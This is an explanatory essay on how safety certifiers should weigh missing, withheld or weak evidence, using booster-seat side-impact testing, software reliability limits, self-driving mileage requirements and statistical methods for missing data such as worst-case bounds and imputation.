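# Missing and unreliable evidence in safety certification

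## Certification decisions and the ways evidence can fall short

Safety certification means checking a product against stated safety requirements and then formally stating that it meets them. Aircraft software, toys and children's car seats all go through some version of it. The certifier relies on evidence such as crash tests, laboratory measurements, engineering calculations and records of use. Often the certifier has to decide even though some of that evidence is missing or comes from a test that the product could hardly have failed.

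Much of the vocabulary comes from the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines certification as a third party's statement that someone has shown that the specified requirements are met. The third party must be independent of the product's provider and have no interest in using the product. A statement issued by the maker itself is called a declaration. Everyday usage is looser, and American regulators write of manufacturers "certifying" their own goods. For simplicity, "certifier" here means whoever makes the decision.

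That decision is narrower than the word "safe" suggests. ISO/IEC define it as the conclusion that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated". A product whose maker has not demonstrated its safety may still be perfectly safe. An assessment can also end with a demonstration that the product fails the requirements, which is a much stronger finding, and a plain "no" covers both. (A rule with three verdicts, accept, reject and undetermined, keeps them apart.)

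The applicant has to demonstrate a claim, a statement about the product that is either true or false. Evidence is any observation that bears on whether the claim is true, and some reasoning has to connect the two. In high-hazard industries, engineers write out that reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), the computer scientist John Rushby describes two ways such a case can go wrong. The evidence may be too weak to support the claim, or the case may have a logical fault or a gap, such as a doubt that everyone overlooked.

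### Who supplies the evidence

The applicant for a certificate usually produces the evidence for it, and how much outsiders are involved varies between systems. In the United States, outsiders play very little part in certifying road vehicles and their equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve or certify products. Manufacturers certify that their own products meet the federal standards, and the agency periodically tests some of them. According to the trade association SEMA, a manufacturer needs a reasonable basis for certifying a product, and engineering analysis or computer simulation can be enough without a crash test. NHTSA contrasts self-certification with the European approach, in which manufacturers submit products to a government body for testing and approval.

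American toy certification combines outside testing with self-certification. An outside laboratory must test nearly every children's product, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has accepted more than 600 laboratories, according to its *Third Party Testing Guidance*. But the manufacturer or importer arranges the testing and issues the certificate once the product passes. The firm is legally responsible for issuing the certificate even when the laboratory helps draft it, according to CPSC's *Children's Product Certificate*.

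It makes sense for the evidence to come from the applicant, who has the product, knows how it works and stands to gain from selling it. But the applicant also knows which tests it ran, which it abandoned and what the films looked like, while the certifier knows only what the applicant submits.

The burden of proof is the duty to supply the evidence, and it falls on whichever party loses if the question stays unresolved. In a criminal trial that party is the prosecution, because the defendant goes free if the evidence is insufficient. A certifier who withholds the certificate until the applicant has made its case puts the burden on the applicant. Where a product can be sold without anyone's permission, the maker can keep selling it while its safety is unresolved, so the burden shifts to whoever suspects that the product is dangerous.

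### Claims that a product can, and claims that it cannot

A safety claim is a statement that a product's risk or failure rate lies within a stated limit, for instance that a shut-off valve fails on fewer than 1% of demands. Some limits are far tighter. Makers of commercial aircraft have to show that no catastrophic failure is expected in the combined operating life of all aircraft of a type, which Rushby translates into between a hundred million and a billion flights. Nobody can fly that many before certification, so even good evidence for a demanding claim falls well short of direct observation. On the account Rushby favours, the certifier reasons indirectly, starting from high confidence (he suggests 90%) that the software contains no faults and adding a growing record of failure-free tests and flights.

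A capability claim is a statement that a system can or cannot do a particular thing. The applicant may hope to show either one, for example that a brake can stop the car or that a toy for a two-year-old cannot release a part small enough to choke on.

American law turns the toy claim into a procedure. CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling* describes a test cylinder about the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three. Anything that fits entirely inside it is a small part. Under eCFR's *§ 1501.4 Size requirements and test procedure*, the tester first tries the whole toy in the cylinder without compressing it. If it does not fit, the tester puts the toy through "use and abuse" tests, which simulate what children do to toys, and then tries each piece that has come off. The toy fails if any piece fits in any orientation, though paper, fabric, string and similar materials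 do not count. A toy that stays in one piece has survived these particular stresses, but the procedure expressly excludes the bite tests found elsewhere in the same regulations, so a pass does not show whether a child's teeth could loosen a part.

The effect of missing evidence depends on whether a safety claim rests on recorded successes or on the absence of recorded failures. The maker of an untested brake has no successful stops to show a certifier, while a toy that nobody has tried to pull apart has a clean record because no failures have been recorded.

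### Four meanings of "no evidence of a problem"

Makers, regulators and newspapers all use the phrase "no evidence of a problem", which can describe at least four different situations. All four have occurred in the United States with children's booster seats, which lift a child so that an adult seat belt fits. The claim at issue is that the seat protects a child when another car hits from the side.

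#### Nobody looked

The United States has had a safety standard for child seats since the 1970s, but its crash test simulated a frontal collision. Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2000 and again in 2012 to develop side-impact rules. The agency proposed a test in 2014 and finalised it in 2022, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213a; Child Restraint Systems* (2025). Accident statistics did not make up for the missing test. Reporters investigating a large manufacturer for ProPublica's *Evenflo, Maker of the “Big Kid” Booster Seat* (February 2020) found no good federal data on how often children in boosters get hurt, or on whether one company's seats do worse than another's. Evenflo's general counsel replied that NHTSA had never raised any of the reporters' criticisms. That may well be true, but NHTSA had little occasion to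 raise them because it had no side-impact standard for these seats.

#### Somebody looked, and the records are gone or withheld

Evenflo ran and filmed its own side-impact tests, but secrecy orders in court cases around the country kept most of that material from the public until ProPublica obtained it. Evenflo's two main competitors, Graco and Dorel, also advertised side-impact protection but declined to share test videos or describe how they ran the tests. An outsider could conclude that tests had probably taken place but could not learn the results.

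Missing evidence is an observation that was due or relevant but that nobody made, recorded or handed over. The term covers both a test that was never run and a film locked in a cabinet. Somebody knows what is on the film, and that difference will matter to a certifier.

#### Somebody looked with a poor method

Evenflo passed booster seats in side-impact tests even though its films showed child-sized dummies thrown far out of their shoulder belts. The company's top booster-seat engineer later admitted under oath that such movement could seriously injure or kill a real child. After each run, a technician ticked "yes" or "no" for "dummy retention", which one technician testified meant whether the dummy had stayed in the seat or ended up on the floor. According to ProPublica, a seat could fail only if the dummy landed on the floor or the booster broke into pieces. The technician who testified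 had worked there for 13 years and could not recall the company ever counting a booster's side-impact test as a failure.

The simulated crash was also mild. Evenflo used a bench that moved at 20 miles per hour and stopped suddenly, and nothing struck it. A company blog compared the test to the government's side-impact tests for cars, one of which drives a 3,015-pound barrier into the vehicle at 38.5 miles per hour.

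This is unreliable evidence, meaning an observation that someone did make, but by a method or from a source that would often give the same result whether or not the claim is true. The films were rather informative, but applying the pass mark lost that information, since a seat that held a child safely and a seat that let the child's head swing towards the door would both have earned a "yes".

Evenflo also cited hundreds of accidents in which children in its Big Kid booster were unhurt or had minor injuries, and its counsel called these records "anecdotal proof" of improved safety. The company had sold more than 18 million of the seats, and even a mediocre seat sold in those numbers would have many such cases. No one can calculate an injury rate from them without also counting the crashes that went badly.

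The physician Alisa Baer granted that much of the investigation's reporting was factually correct, but wrote in *The Car Seat Lady's Response to ProPublica's Booster Article* that the article left out a large amount of evidence that complicates the story. Even if she is right about boosters in general, the test would not help show it. Later the same year, a congressional inquiry harshly criticized the industry in the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *Booster Seat Manufacturers Give Parents Dangerous Advice* (2020), whose subtitle includes the words "Meaningless Safety Testing".

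#### Somebody looked well and found nothing

The federal test finalised in 2022 is an example of a serious search. NHTSA mounts a vehicle seat and a car door on a sled and reproduces a 30-mile-per-hour collision, using one dummy representing a three-year-old in a side impact and another the size of a twelve-month-old. The agency says the child seat should restrain the child, prevent harmful contact between the head and the door or seat structure, and reduce the forces on the chest. The requirement now applies to child seats made after 5 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Updated federal car seat safety requirements go into effect* (2026).

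When a seat meets the limits in the federal test, the outcome is a null result, meaning that someone carried out a search or test and found no harm or no difference. Evenflo's "yes" on the retention form was also a null result, and an advertisement could describe a seat with either result as "side-impact tested". The federal result deserves more weight because a dangerous seat would have had a real chance of failing that test.

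However, it deserves that weight only for the conditions it covers. The test simulates one kind of crash at one speed, and the rule covers seats for children under 40 pounds, as Good Morning America reported. A parent can learn little from a pass about how a seat would protect a heavier child or perform at a much higher speed. A new model's pass is also not evidence about older seats already in use, which the rule doesn't cover.

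### The two errors

A certifier can certify an unsafe product or refuse a safe one.

Certifying an unsafe product harms people who relied on the certificate and could not check it. ProPublica described the case of Jillian Brown, a five-year-old weighing just under 37 pounds who was sitting in an Evenflo Big Kid booster in 2016 when a car hit the opposite side of her family's car. She is paralysed from the neck down. Her father sued Evenflo, which blames driver error for her injuries and maintains that the seat performed as designed. Whoever is right, a side-impact requirement is meant to prevent injuries like hers.

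The harm from refusing a safe product is less visible, because the product never reaches the shops. In November 2024 a group of mostly smaller manufacturers asked NHTSA to postpone the June 2025 side-impact deadline for child seats. They argued that laboratories had too little sled time available and that parents would face fewer seats at higher prices. Presumably some of the seats at risk would have passed if they could have been tested. The agency moved the deadline to December 2026, which let seats that had not been tested for side impact stay on sale for another seventeen months. It had already excluded harnesses from the side-impact standard. Harnesses are not designed to protect a child in a side collision, but some children need them, and a strict requirement would have made them unavailable.

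A certifier can err by approving an unsafe product or by rejecting a safe one. With the same evidence, guarding harder against one error makes the other more common. Better evidence can reduce both, but gathering it takes money and laboratory time and delays products.

### Three ways to treat a gap

Suppose a booster-seat maker schedules ten side-impact tests using a sound method. The file it submits contains eight reports, all passes, and is missing the other two.

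The certifier could treat the gap as favourable and pass the seat because the file contains no failures. Evenflo argued this way when it appealed to the regulator's silence. The certifier could instead treat the gap as neutral, counting the eight passes as evidence but giving the two missing reports no weight either way, so that whatever those runs would have settled stays open. Or the certifier could treat the gap as adverse and hold the missing reports against the seat, perhaps by scoring them as failures or by suspecting that the maker had a reason to lose them.

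Certifiers can easily mishandle missing evidence while trying to be neutral. If a certifier drops two runs with missing results and reports "eight out of eight", that figure describes all ten runs only if the missing two went like the rest, which nobody has shown.

Consumer law has a rule similar to adverse treatment. The CPSC warns that a firm that fails to furnish a certificate for a children's product faces enforcement for that failure alone, even if the product is safe. The penalty is for breaching a duty and doesn't establish that the product is dangerous. A certifier who treats missing evidence as a sign of danger is making a further inference, and its strength depends on why the evidence is missing. If a flood in the laboratory's archive destroyed reports of passes and failures alike, their absence would not suggest danger. But if the maker watched the test films before deciding which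 reports to send, the missing reports may be the ones that recorded failures.

Treating missing reports as neutral is appealing when nobody knows why they are missing, but a certifier who does this still has to decide whether shops may sell the seat tomorrow.

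## When finding nothing is evidence of safety

A maker who says that a seat is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous is making an argument from ignorance. A critic who says the seat is dangerous because nobody has proved it safe is making the same mistake. The philosopher John Locke coined the Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690. He used it for a debating tactic in which one side insists that the other must either accept its proof or produce a better one. Later writers extended the name to any argument that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it.

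Some arguments from a lack of evidence are reasonable, as the philosopher Douglas Walton pointed out in the 1990s. Someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk can conclude that there is none. This assumes that any milk in the fridge would have been visible. An acquittal for lack of proof is different because it decides how to treat the defendant without showing that they are innocent.

### Absence of evidence

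*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) applies the popular warning in its title to medical trials. One trial compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein as treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. A reported calculation had called for 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

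The same mistake delayed recognition of a useful heart drug. Researchers had run 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks, mostly with streptokinase. Only five showed a statistically significant benefit, but together the trials showed 22% lower mortality. According to Altman and Bland, doctors were slow to appreciate the drug because most of the individual trials had been inconclusive.

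They also asked whether a lack of clear evidence could justify doing nothing about suspected public health risks, such as the possible spread of "mad cow disease" to people and a suggested link between cot deaths and antimony in mattresses. In August 1995 an official could have said "there is no clear evidence" about either one. The following year the British government announced that the cattle disease had probably infected people, and in 1998 an expert inquiry rejected the mattress theory.

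### Why a clean search must count for something

Taken literally, the slogan conflicts with probability theory. The objection comes from Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise as evidence comes in. It runs as follows:

1. A test will either find harm or find none.
2. Finding harm would make danger more probable than it was before the test.
3. The probability of danger before the test is an average of the two probabilities that could follow it, weighted by how likely each outcome is.
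4. If one of those two numbers is above the average, the other must be below it, so finding no harm makes danger less probable.

The third step is a theorem:

P(danger) = P(danger | harm found) × P(harm found) + P(danger | none found) × P(none found)

Finding no harm is evidence of safety if somebody ran a test that is more likely to find harm in a dangerous product than in a safe one. If nobody tested the product, it was certain that nobody would find harm this way, so the lack of findings is not evidence that the product is safe.

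How far a clean result lowers the probability of danger depends on the share of dangerous products the test detects. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 products reaching a certifier are dangerous, and that the test never flags a safe one. A test that detects 90% of the dangerous products misses 20, which pass along with the 800 safe ones. A product with a clean result then has a 20 in 820 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%. If the test detects only 10%, it misses 180, and the chance after a clean result is 180 in 980, or about 18.4%, compared with 20% with no test.

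The difference between these tests is captured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the safety claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A safe product always passes the better test and a dangerous one passes a tenth of the time, so a pass has a ratio of 10. A pass on the weaker test has a ratio of about 1.1, and having no test at all has a ratio of 1. The certifier updates the odds of safety by multiplying them by the ratio. The odds start at 4 to 1, and a pass on the better test raises them to 40 to 1.

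The octreotide trial was even less informative than the weaker test. Altman and Bland put its chance of a significant result at 5% if the treatments really differed by a clinically worthwhile amount. Under the usual convention, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. "No significant difference" was therefore about 95% likely either way, and the likelihood ratio was about 1. The data were a little more informative than the result of the significance test, which is why Altman and Bland tell readers to look at the range of differences consistent with the data.

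Weak tests can add up. If their misses are independent, 22 tests that each detect 10% of dangers are about as good as one test that detects 90%. They add up to much less if they all miss the same dangers. A tester who repeated the American toy test a hundred times would still learn nothing about bites.

Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* uses the study of the distant past to object to the probabilistic account. In the version he attacks, finding nothing counts as evidence only when researchers had strongly expected to find something. Geologists and palaeontologists rarely have that expectation, because so little survives, yet they still argue from what they haven't found. Brewer thinks this is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That may justify further research, but a certificate is a public statement that someone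 has already demonstrated the claim. The likelihood ratio also doesn't require a strong expectation, since a failed search that had a small chance of success still provides a small amount of evidence.

### How much a run of clean tests shows

Many safety claims are about rates, for example that a shut-off valve fails on fewer than 1% of demands. Suppose an engineer tests the valve *n* times without a failure. If the tests are independent and the true failure probability is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

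The valve therefore needs about 300 demands without a failure. One failure along the way pushes the requirement to roughly 470. The eight passing reports in the earlier booster-seat example would leave open any failure rate up to about 31%. (The shortcut gives 37.5%, because it overstates the limit when *n* is small.)

The 95% figure means that a valve that fails on 1% of demands would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty. This doesn't make the valve 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible it was before the trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred demands on one valve in a warm laboratory may be very weak evidence of how it will behave after a winter outdoors.

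### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three requires a discouraging amount of testing when the permitted failure rate is very low. Civil aircraft requirements allow fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for some critical systems. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this requirement is reasonable. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single unit.

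*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works through a similar case. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission and assumes a constant failure rate. On average, the system would run for ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. To support the claimed failure rate with 95% confidence, they would have to test for three times as long without seeing a failure.

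Butler and Finelli also looked for ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far, but they estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing in one program would take about 340,000 years. Another is to test faster, which helps when a system rarely receives an input. If a system handles one input a day and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait drops to 1.32 years. A flight-control computer already handles about ten or more inputs a second, so its testing can't be sped up much.

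Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the programmers tend to make the same mistakes, coincident failures might occur once in ten million hours. Testers who ran that system for a century would still have about a 92% chance of seeing none. Butler and Finelli warn that testers may be tempted to conclude from such a record that the versions fail independently, which in this case would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. In an experiment they describe with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

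Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods. An observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, and then sees *t* hours without failure, should give the system an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. After a thousand hours without failure, this observer should give it an even chance of surviving a thousand more, but only about a 9% chance of surviving ten thousand more. To conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million, an observer must have believed roughly that before the test began. That confidence comes mainly from other evidence, such as the system's design and development history, which also needs scrutiny.

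Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which made it more important to know whether the test equipment and the method for judging each output could be trusted. If there is a 5% chance that the equipment cannot register a failure at all, no number of clean runs can push the likelihood ratio above 20. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, although others had often credited them with one. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget.

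#### The 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that these cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation correctly applies the rule of three to the human fatality rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

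The choice of benchmark is more debatable. Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, but deaths in the same crash are not independent events. The website Driverless Future counted fatal crashes instead and got 291 million miles, so the correction makes little difference. The confidence level matters much more. The website also calculated that accepting 50% confidence would cut the distance to 67 million miles.

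The 275 million mile requirement assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. RAND estimates that showing the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the approximation. It probably has little effect on the 5 billion figure either, because cars 20% safer than human drivers would still have more than 40 deaths over that distance, and Kalra and Paddock consider the approximation usable for more than 30 deaths.

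The table applies the rule of three to the claims discussed so far.

| Rate to rule out | Failure-free record needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 valve failure per 100 demands | 300 demands |
| 77 reported road injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 catastrophic aircraft failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

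Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths, so mileage alone is not enough to show safety. Kalra and Paddock also objected that nobody could drive so far before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo built up its mileage while carrying passengers.

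The evidence on more common harms is much stronger. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles. It also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped, so the record doesn't show how they would do on an unmapped rural road.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, makes a more basic objection. It argues that treating a self-driving car's mileage as the only thing known about it is unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions first. The contributor prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. That seems right, although the result then depends heavily on whether the earlier confidence was justified. The contributor still finds the simple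 calculation useful as a check on optimism, because people still claim high levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

### When a missing result counts against the applicant

A missing result is more suspicious when the applicant could easily have supplied it. Nobody faults a car maker for not driving 275 million test miles before its first sale, because no maker could drive that many.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of what buyers should conclude when a seller withholds information. Suppose every booster seat has a crash score that its maker knows and can prove at no cost, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If buyers assume that a seat with no published score is average, every maker with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining seats average 25, so makers with scores between 25 and 50 publish too. This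 repeats until only the maker of the worst seat has no reason to publish. Buyers can then treat a missing score as a sign of the lowest score.

Courts reached a similar idea much earlier. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The goldsmith did not produce the stones at trial. The judge told the jury that unless he did, they should presume the worst against him and value the stones as the finest that would fit the setting. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It discourages people from destroying evidence, and it is often good reasoning, since someone holding poor stones could have saved money by showing them.

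The strength of the inference depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a report is to go missing if the product is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose again that 20% of products are dangerous, and that makers use the test that detects 90% of dangers. They submit passes and hide failures, and laboratories lose 10% of reports by accident. A report then goes missing 10% of the time for a safe product and 91% of the time for a dangerous one, so a missing report raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 70%. If laboratories lose 80% of reports by accident, the probability rises only to about 23%. If makers never hide anything, a missing report leaves the probability at 20%.

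American federal courts make a similar distinction for lost electronic records. Under a rule in force since 2015, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost information was unfavourable only after finding that the party responsible intended to deprive its opponent of it. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that information lost through negligence could have favoured either side. A certifier has less reason to insist on proof of intent, because withholding a certificate is not a punishment. But a test report lost through negligence could likewise have supported or weakened the case for safety.

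The disclosure argument also weakens when a manufacturer has reasons other than bad results not to test or publish. A small manufacturer may skip a crash test because it cannot afford one, however good its seat is. Graco and Dorel could have had a reason to withhold their side-impact films even if the films were reassuring, since rivals and opposing lawyers would have studied them. Their refusal is some evidence against the seats, but much weaker evidence than if they had no other reason to refuse.

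An applicant may also not know the result, because it never ran the test or because the equipment failed halfway through. When buyers cannot tell whether a seller has no results or is withholding them, they have less reason to treat silence as a sign of bad results, so sellers with mediocre results can stay silent too. A certifier can make this harder by requiring applicants to register every test before it starts and having the laboratory send the results directly to the certifier. If a report is still missing after that, there are fewer innocent explanations.

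## How missing data widens the range of possible answers

Registering tests in advance lets a certifier know that a report is missing, but not what it contained. The booster-seat maker that submitted eight passes from ten tests may have had zero, one or two failures, so the failure rate in those ten tests was between 0% and 20%. The eight passes can't narrow that range, because they are compatible with any results from the other two tests.

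The economist Charles Manski has worked on this kind of problem since the 1980s. He first finds every answer the data allow, then adds assumptions to see how far each narrows the range.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a certifier wants to know what share of test runs ended in failure, and some runs have no record. The overall failure rate is an average of two rates, weighted by the share of runs behind each:

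failure rate = (rate in recorded runs × share recorded) + (rate in missing runs × share missing)

The certifier can calculate everything on the right-hand side except the rate in the missing runs, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Putting in 0% gives the lowest possible failure rate, and putting in 100% gives the highest:

lowest = rate in recorded runs × share recorded

highest = lowest + share missing

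Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derived these worst-case bounds for the probability of any event. The gap between them equals the share of missing runs. If 5% are missing, the range is five percentage points wide, regardless of how the recorded runs went.

Strict safety claims are very sensitive to missing data. If a product's failure rate must be below 1% and at least 1% of the runs are missing, the certifier cannot establish the claim from the records alone, even if every recorded run was a success. But ten recorded failures in a batch of 1,000 are enough to refute it, whatever happened in the missing runs.

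### A batch of 1,000 test runs

Suppose a manufacturer has to show that its product fails on fewer than 1% of runs. It carries out 1,000 runs but has records of only 950, four of which were failures. If the certifier ignores the 50 missing runs, the calculated failure rate is 4 in 950, or 0.42%. If all the missing runs were successes, the actual rate for the batch is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. If they were all failures, it is 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%. The 1% limit lies inside that range, so the certifier can't tell from the records whether even this batch met it.

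The certifier also has to allow for sampling error, because 1,000 runs are only a sample of what the product will do in use. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the record shows no failures, and the same reasoning extends to records with a few.

| Assumption about the 50 missing runs | Failure rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.42% | 0.96% |
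| All succeeded | 0.40% | 0.91% |
| One failed | 0.50% | 1.05% |
| Six failed | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| All failed | 5.4% | 6.7% |

A certifier who drops the missing runs gets an upper limit of 0.96% and passes the product. The calculation is valid if the gaps are unrelated to the results, because the 950 runs are then just a smaller sample. But a single failure among the missing 50 would have put the limit for the full batch at 1.05%. Even if the missing runs failed at the same rate as the recorded ones, the chance of at least one failure among them would be about 19%.

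Suppose the maker carries out a larger test of 100,000 runs, again loses 5% of the records, and finds 400 failures in the 95,000 that remain. The upper limit from the recorded runs falls to about 0.46%, because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. The worst-case bounds are still 0.4% and 5.4%, because the maker now has 5,000 unknown results instead of 50. *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), an expert panel report from the US National Research Council, makes the same point about patients who drop out of drug trials. Without an assumption about the missing patients, even an infinite sample would not give a single answer.

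Finding the lost records works much better. If the maker recovers 45 of the 50 lost records and all of them are successes, the highest possible failure rate in the batch drops to 9 in 1,000, or 0.9%. Sampling error would still put the upper limit above 1%. The panel similarly advises drug trial researchers to consider tracking down at least a random sample of the dropouts.

### Why the records are missing

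Before treating a gap in the data as an unknown result, the certifier should check that a result existed. The National Research Council panel gives the example of an AIDS trial that measures patients' immune cells. A patient who moved away still had a cell count that nobody measured, but it is less clear that a patient who died has a "missing" count at all. Similarly, a test run that the laboratory cancelled has no result to recover.

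Statisticians classify gaps that do hide a result using a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976. His terms are easy to misread, so it helps to apply them to the 1,000 runs.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the gaps are unrelated to the outcomes and to anything else the researchers measured. For example, if a clerk spilled coffee on a shuffled pile of reports and ruined 50 of them, the remaining reports would still be a fair sample of all the runs.

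Data are *missing at random* when the recorded information fully accounts for any pattern in the gaps. Suppose that 800 of the runs took place in a warm room and 200 in the cold, where the recorder often froze. The maker has records of 790 warm runs with one failure and 160 cold runs with three. If the missing runs failed at the same rate as the recorded runs at the same temperature, the certifier can calculate a failure rate for each temperature and weight the two rates by 800 and 200. The weighted rate is 0.48%, slightly higher than the 0.42% among all recorded runs, because cold runs are underrepresented in the records.

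Researchers sometimes know this condition holds because they caused the gaps themselves. The panel describes a trial of two blood-pressure drugs in which patients left the main phase if their reading four or eight weeks in was above 110. This rule removed 39 of 218 patients on one drug and 55 of 211 on the other. These patients' later readings on the assigned treatment are missing, but the researchers have the earlier readings that explain why.

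Data are *missing not at random* when whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after accounting for everything that was recorded. This would happen if the product sometimes crashed badly enough to stop the recorder. Most or all of the 50 missing runs could then be failures.

The certifier can test whether the gaps are completely random. In the example, a fifth of the cold runs are missing and only about 1% of the warm ones, so they clearly aren't. But nothing in the recorded data can show whether the missing cold runs went like the recorded ones. The file would be the same whether all 40 had succeeded or all 40 had failed. Any justification for assuming they were alike has to come from outside the file, which is why the panel wants researchers to document the reason for each missing value. For example, a certifier could check whether the recorder also freezes with no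 product attached.

### Filling the gaps

Imputation means filling each gap with an artificial value and then analysing the completed data. One common method in drug trials replaces a patient's missing later measurements with the last one recorded. The panel explains that this method can make a drug look better than it is, despite its reputation for being cautious. If patients quit the trial because of side effects and their disease then gets worse, the analysis keeps using measurements from before the decline. The panel advises against relying on this method for the main analysis unless it is scientifically justified.

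Rubin developed a more careful method called multiple imputation. A computer fills the gaps with plausible values drawn from a statistical model, repeats this perhaps ten times, and analyses each completed data set. The final estimate is the average of the ten results, and the stated uncertainty includes how much they differ. But all ten results rely on the same model, so their differences don't reveal whether the model is wrong. If the model gives missing runs the same failure rate as recorded ones, the estimate for the 1,000-run batch will be about 0.42% even if all 50 missing runs failed.

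Manski (2022), in *Inference with Imputed Data*, refers to the appeal of such methods as "the allure of making stuff up". He quotes an unusually frank Census Bureau document on the American Housing Survey, which admits that the bureau does not know how close its imputed answers are to the true ones. An example in *Inference with Imputed Data* concerns the American poverty rate in 2001, when 43.6% of the families interviewed had missing income data. The bureau's imputations gave a poverty rate of 14.6%, while the bounds ran from 11.0% to 31.5%. (That range is narrower than 43.6 points, presumably because many families with a missing answer had reported enough other income to rule out poverty.)

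A certifier can also narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the missing runs differ from the recorded ones. If the maker can justify assuming that the missing runs failed at most ten times as often, those 50 runs add at most about two failures, and the range shrinks to between 0.4% and 0.61%. All of this narrowing comes from the assumption, because the data have not changed. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

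In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst works out how bad the missing results would have to be to overturn the conclusion, then judges whether that is plausible. For the failure rate in the batch, the tipping point is six failures in the missing 50. That rate of 12% is about 28 times the recorded rate and would be surprising unless failures themselves caused the gaps, so the maker has a decent argument that this batch met the limit. The argument that the product meets the limit is poor, because it must also allow for sampling error. The tipping point is then one failure, which wouldn't be surprising at all.

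The National Research Council panel regards a result as equivocal if plausible assumptions about the missing data would overturn it. It recommended that all trials report how sensitive their findings are to those assumptions. In 2015, the US drug regulator, the FDA, told makers of HIV drugs that there is no single best way to handle missing data. It warned that leaving out patients with missing data could bias the results, and asked makers to specify their method in the trial's protocol or analysis plan. The European Medicines Agency has its own guideline, *Missing data in confirmatory clinical trials*. Slides from a 2025 workshop of EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, list a planned revision to bring the guideline into line with international guidance from 2019.

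### Counting gaps against the claim

A certifier who only wants to know whether a claim is safe to accept needs to calculate only the unfavourable bound. Many HIV trials do something like this. Their main result is the share of patients with very little virus in their blood after, say, 48 weeks, and they count patients with no measurement as treatment failures. This gives the lowest success rate compatible with the data, so if the drug still meets a fixed target, the missing measurements cannot change that conclusion.

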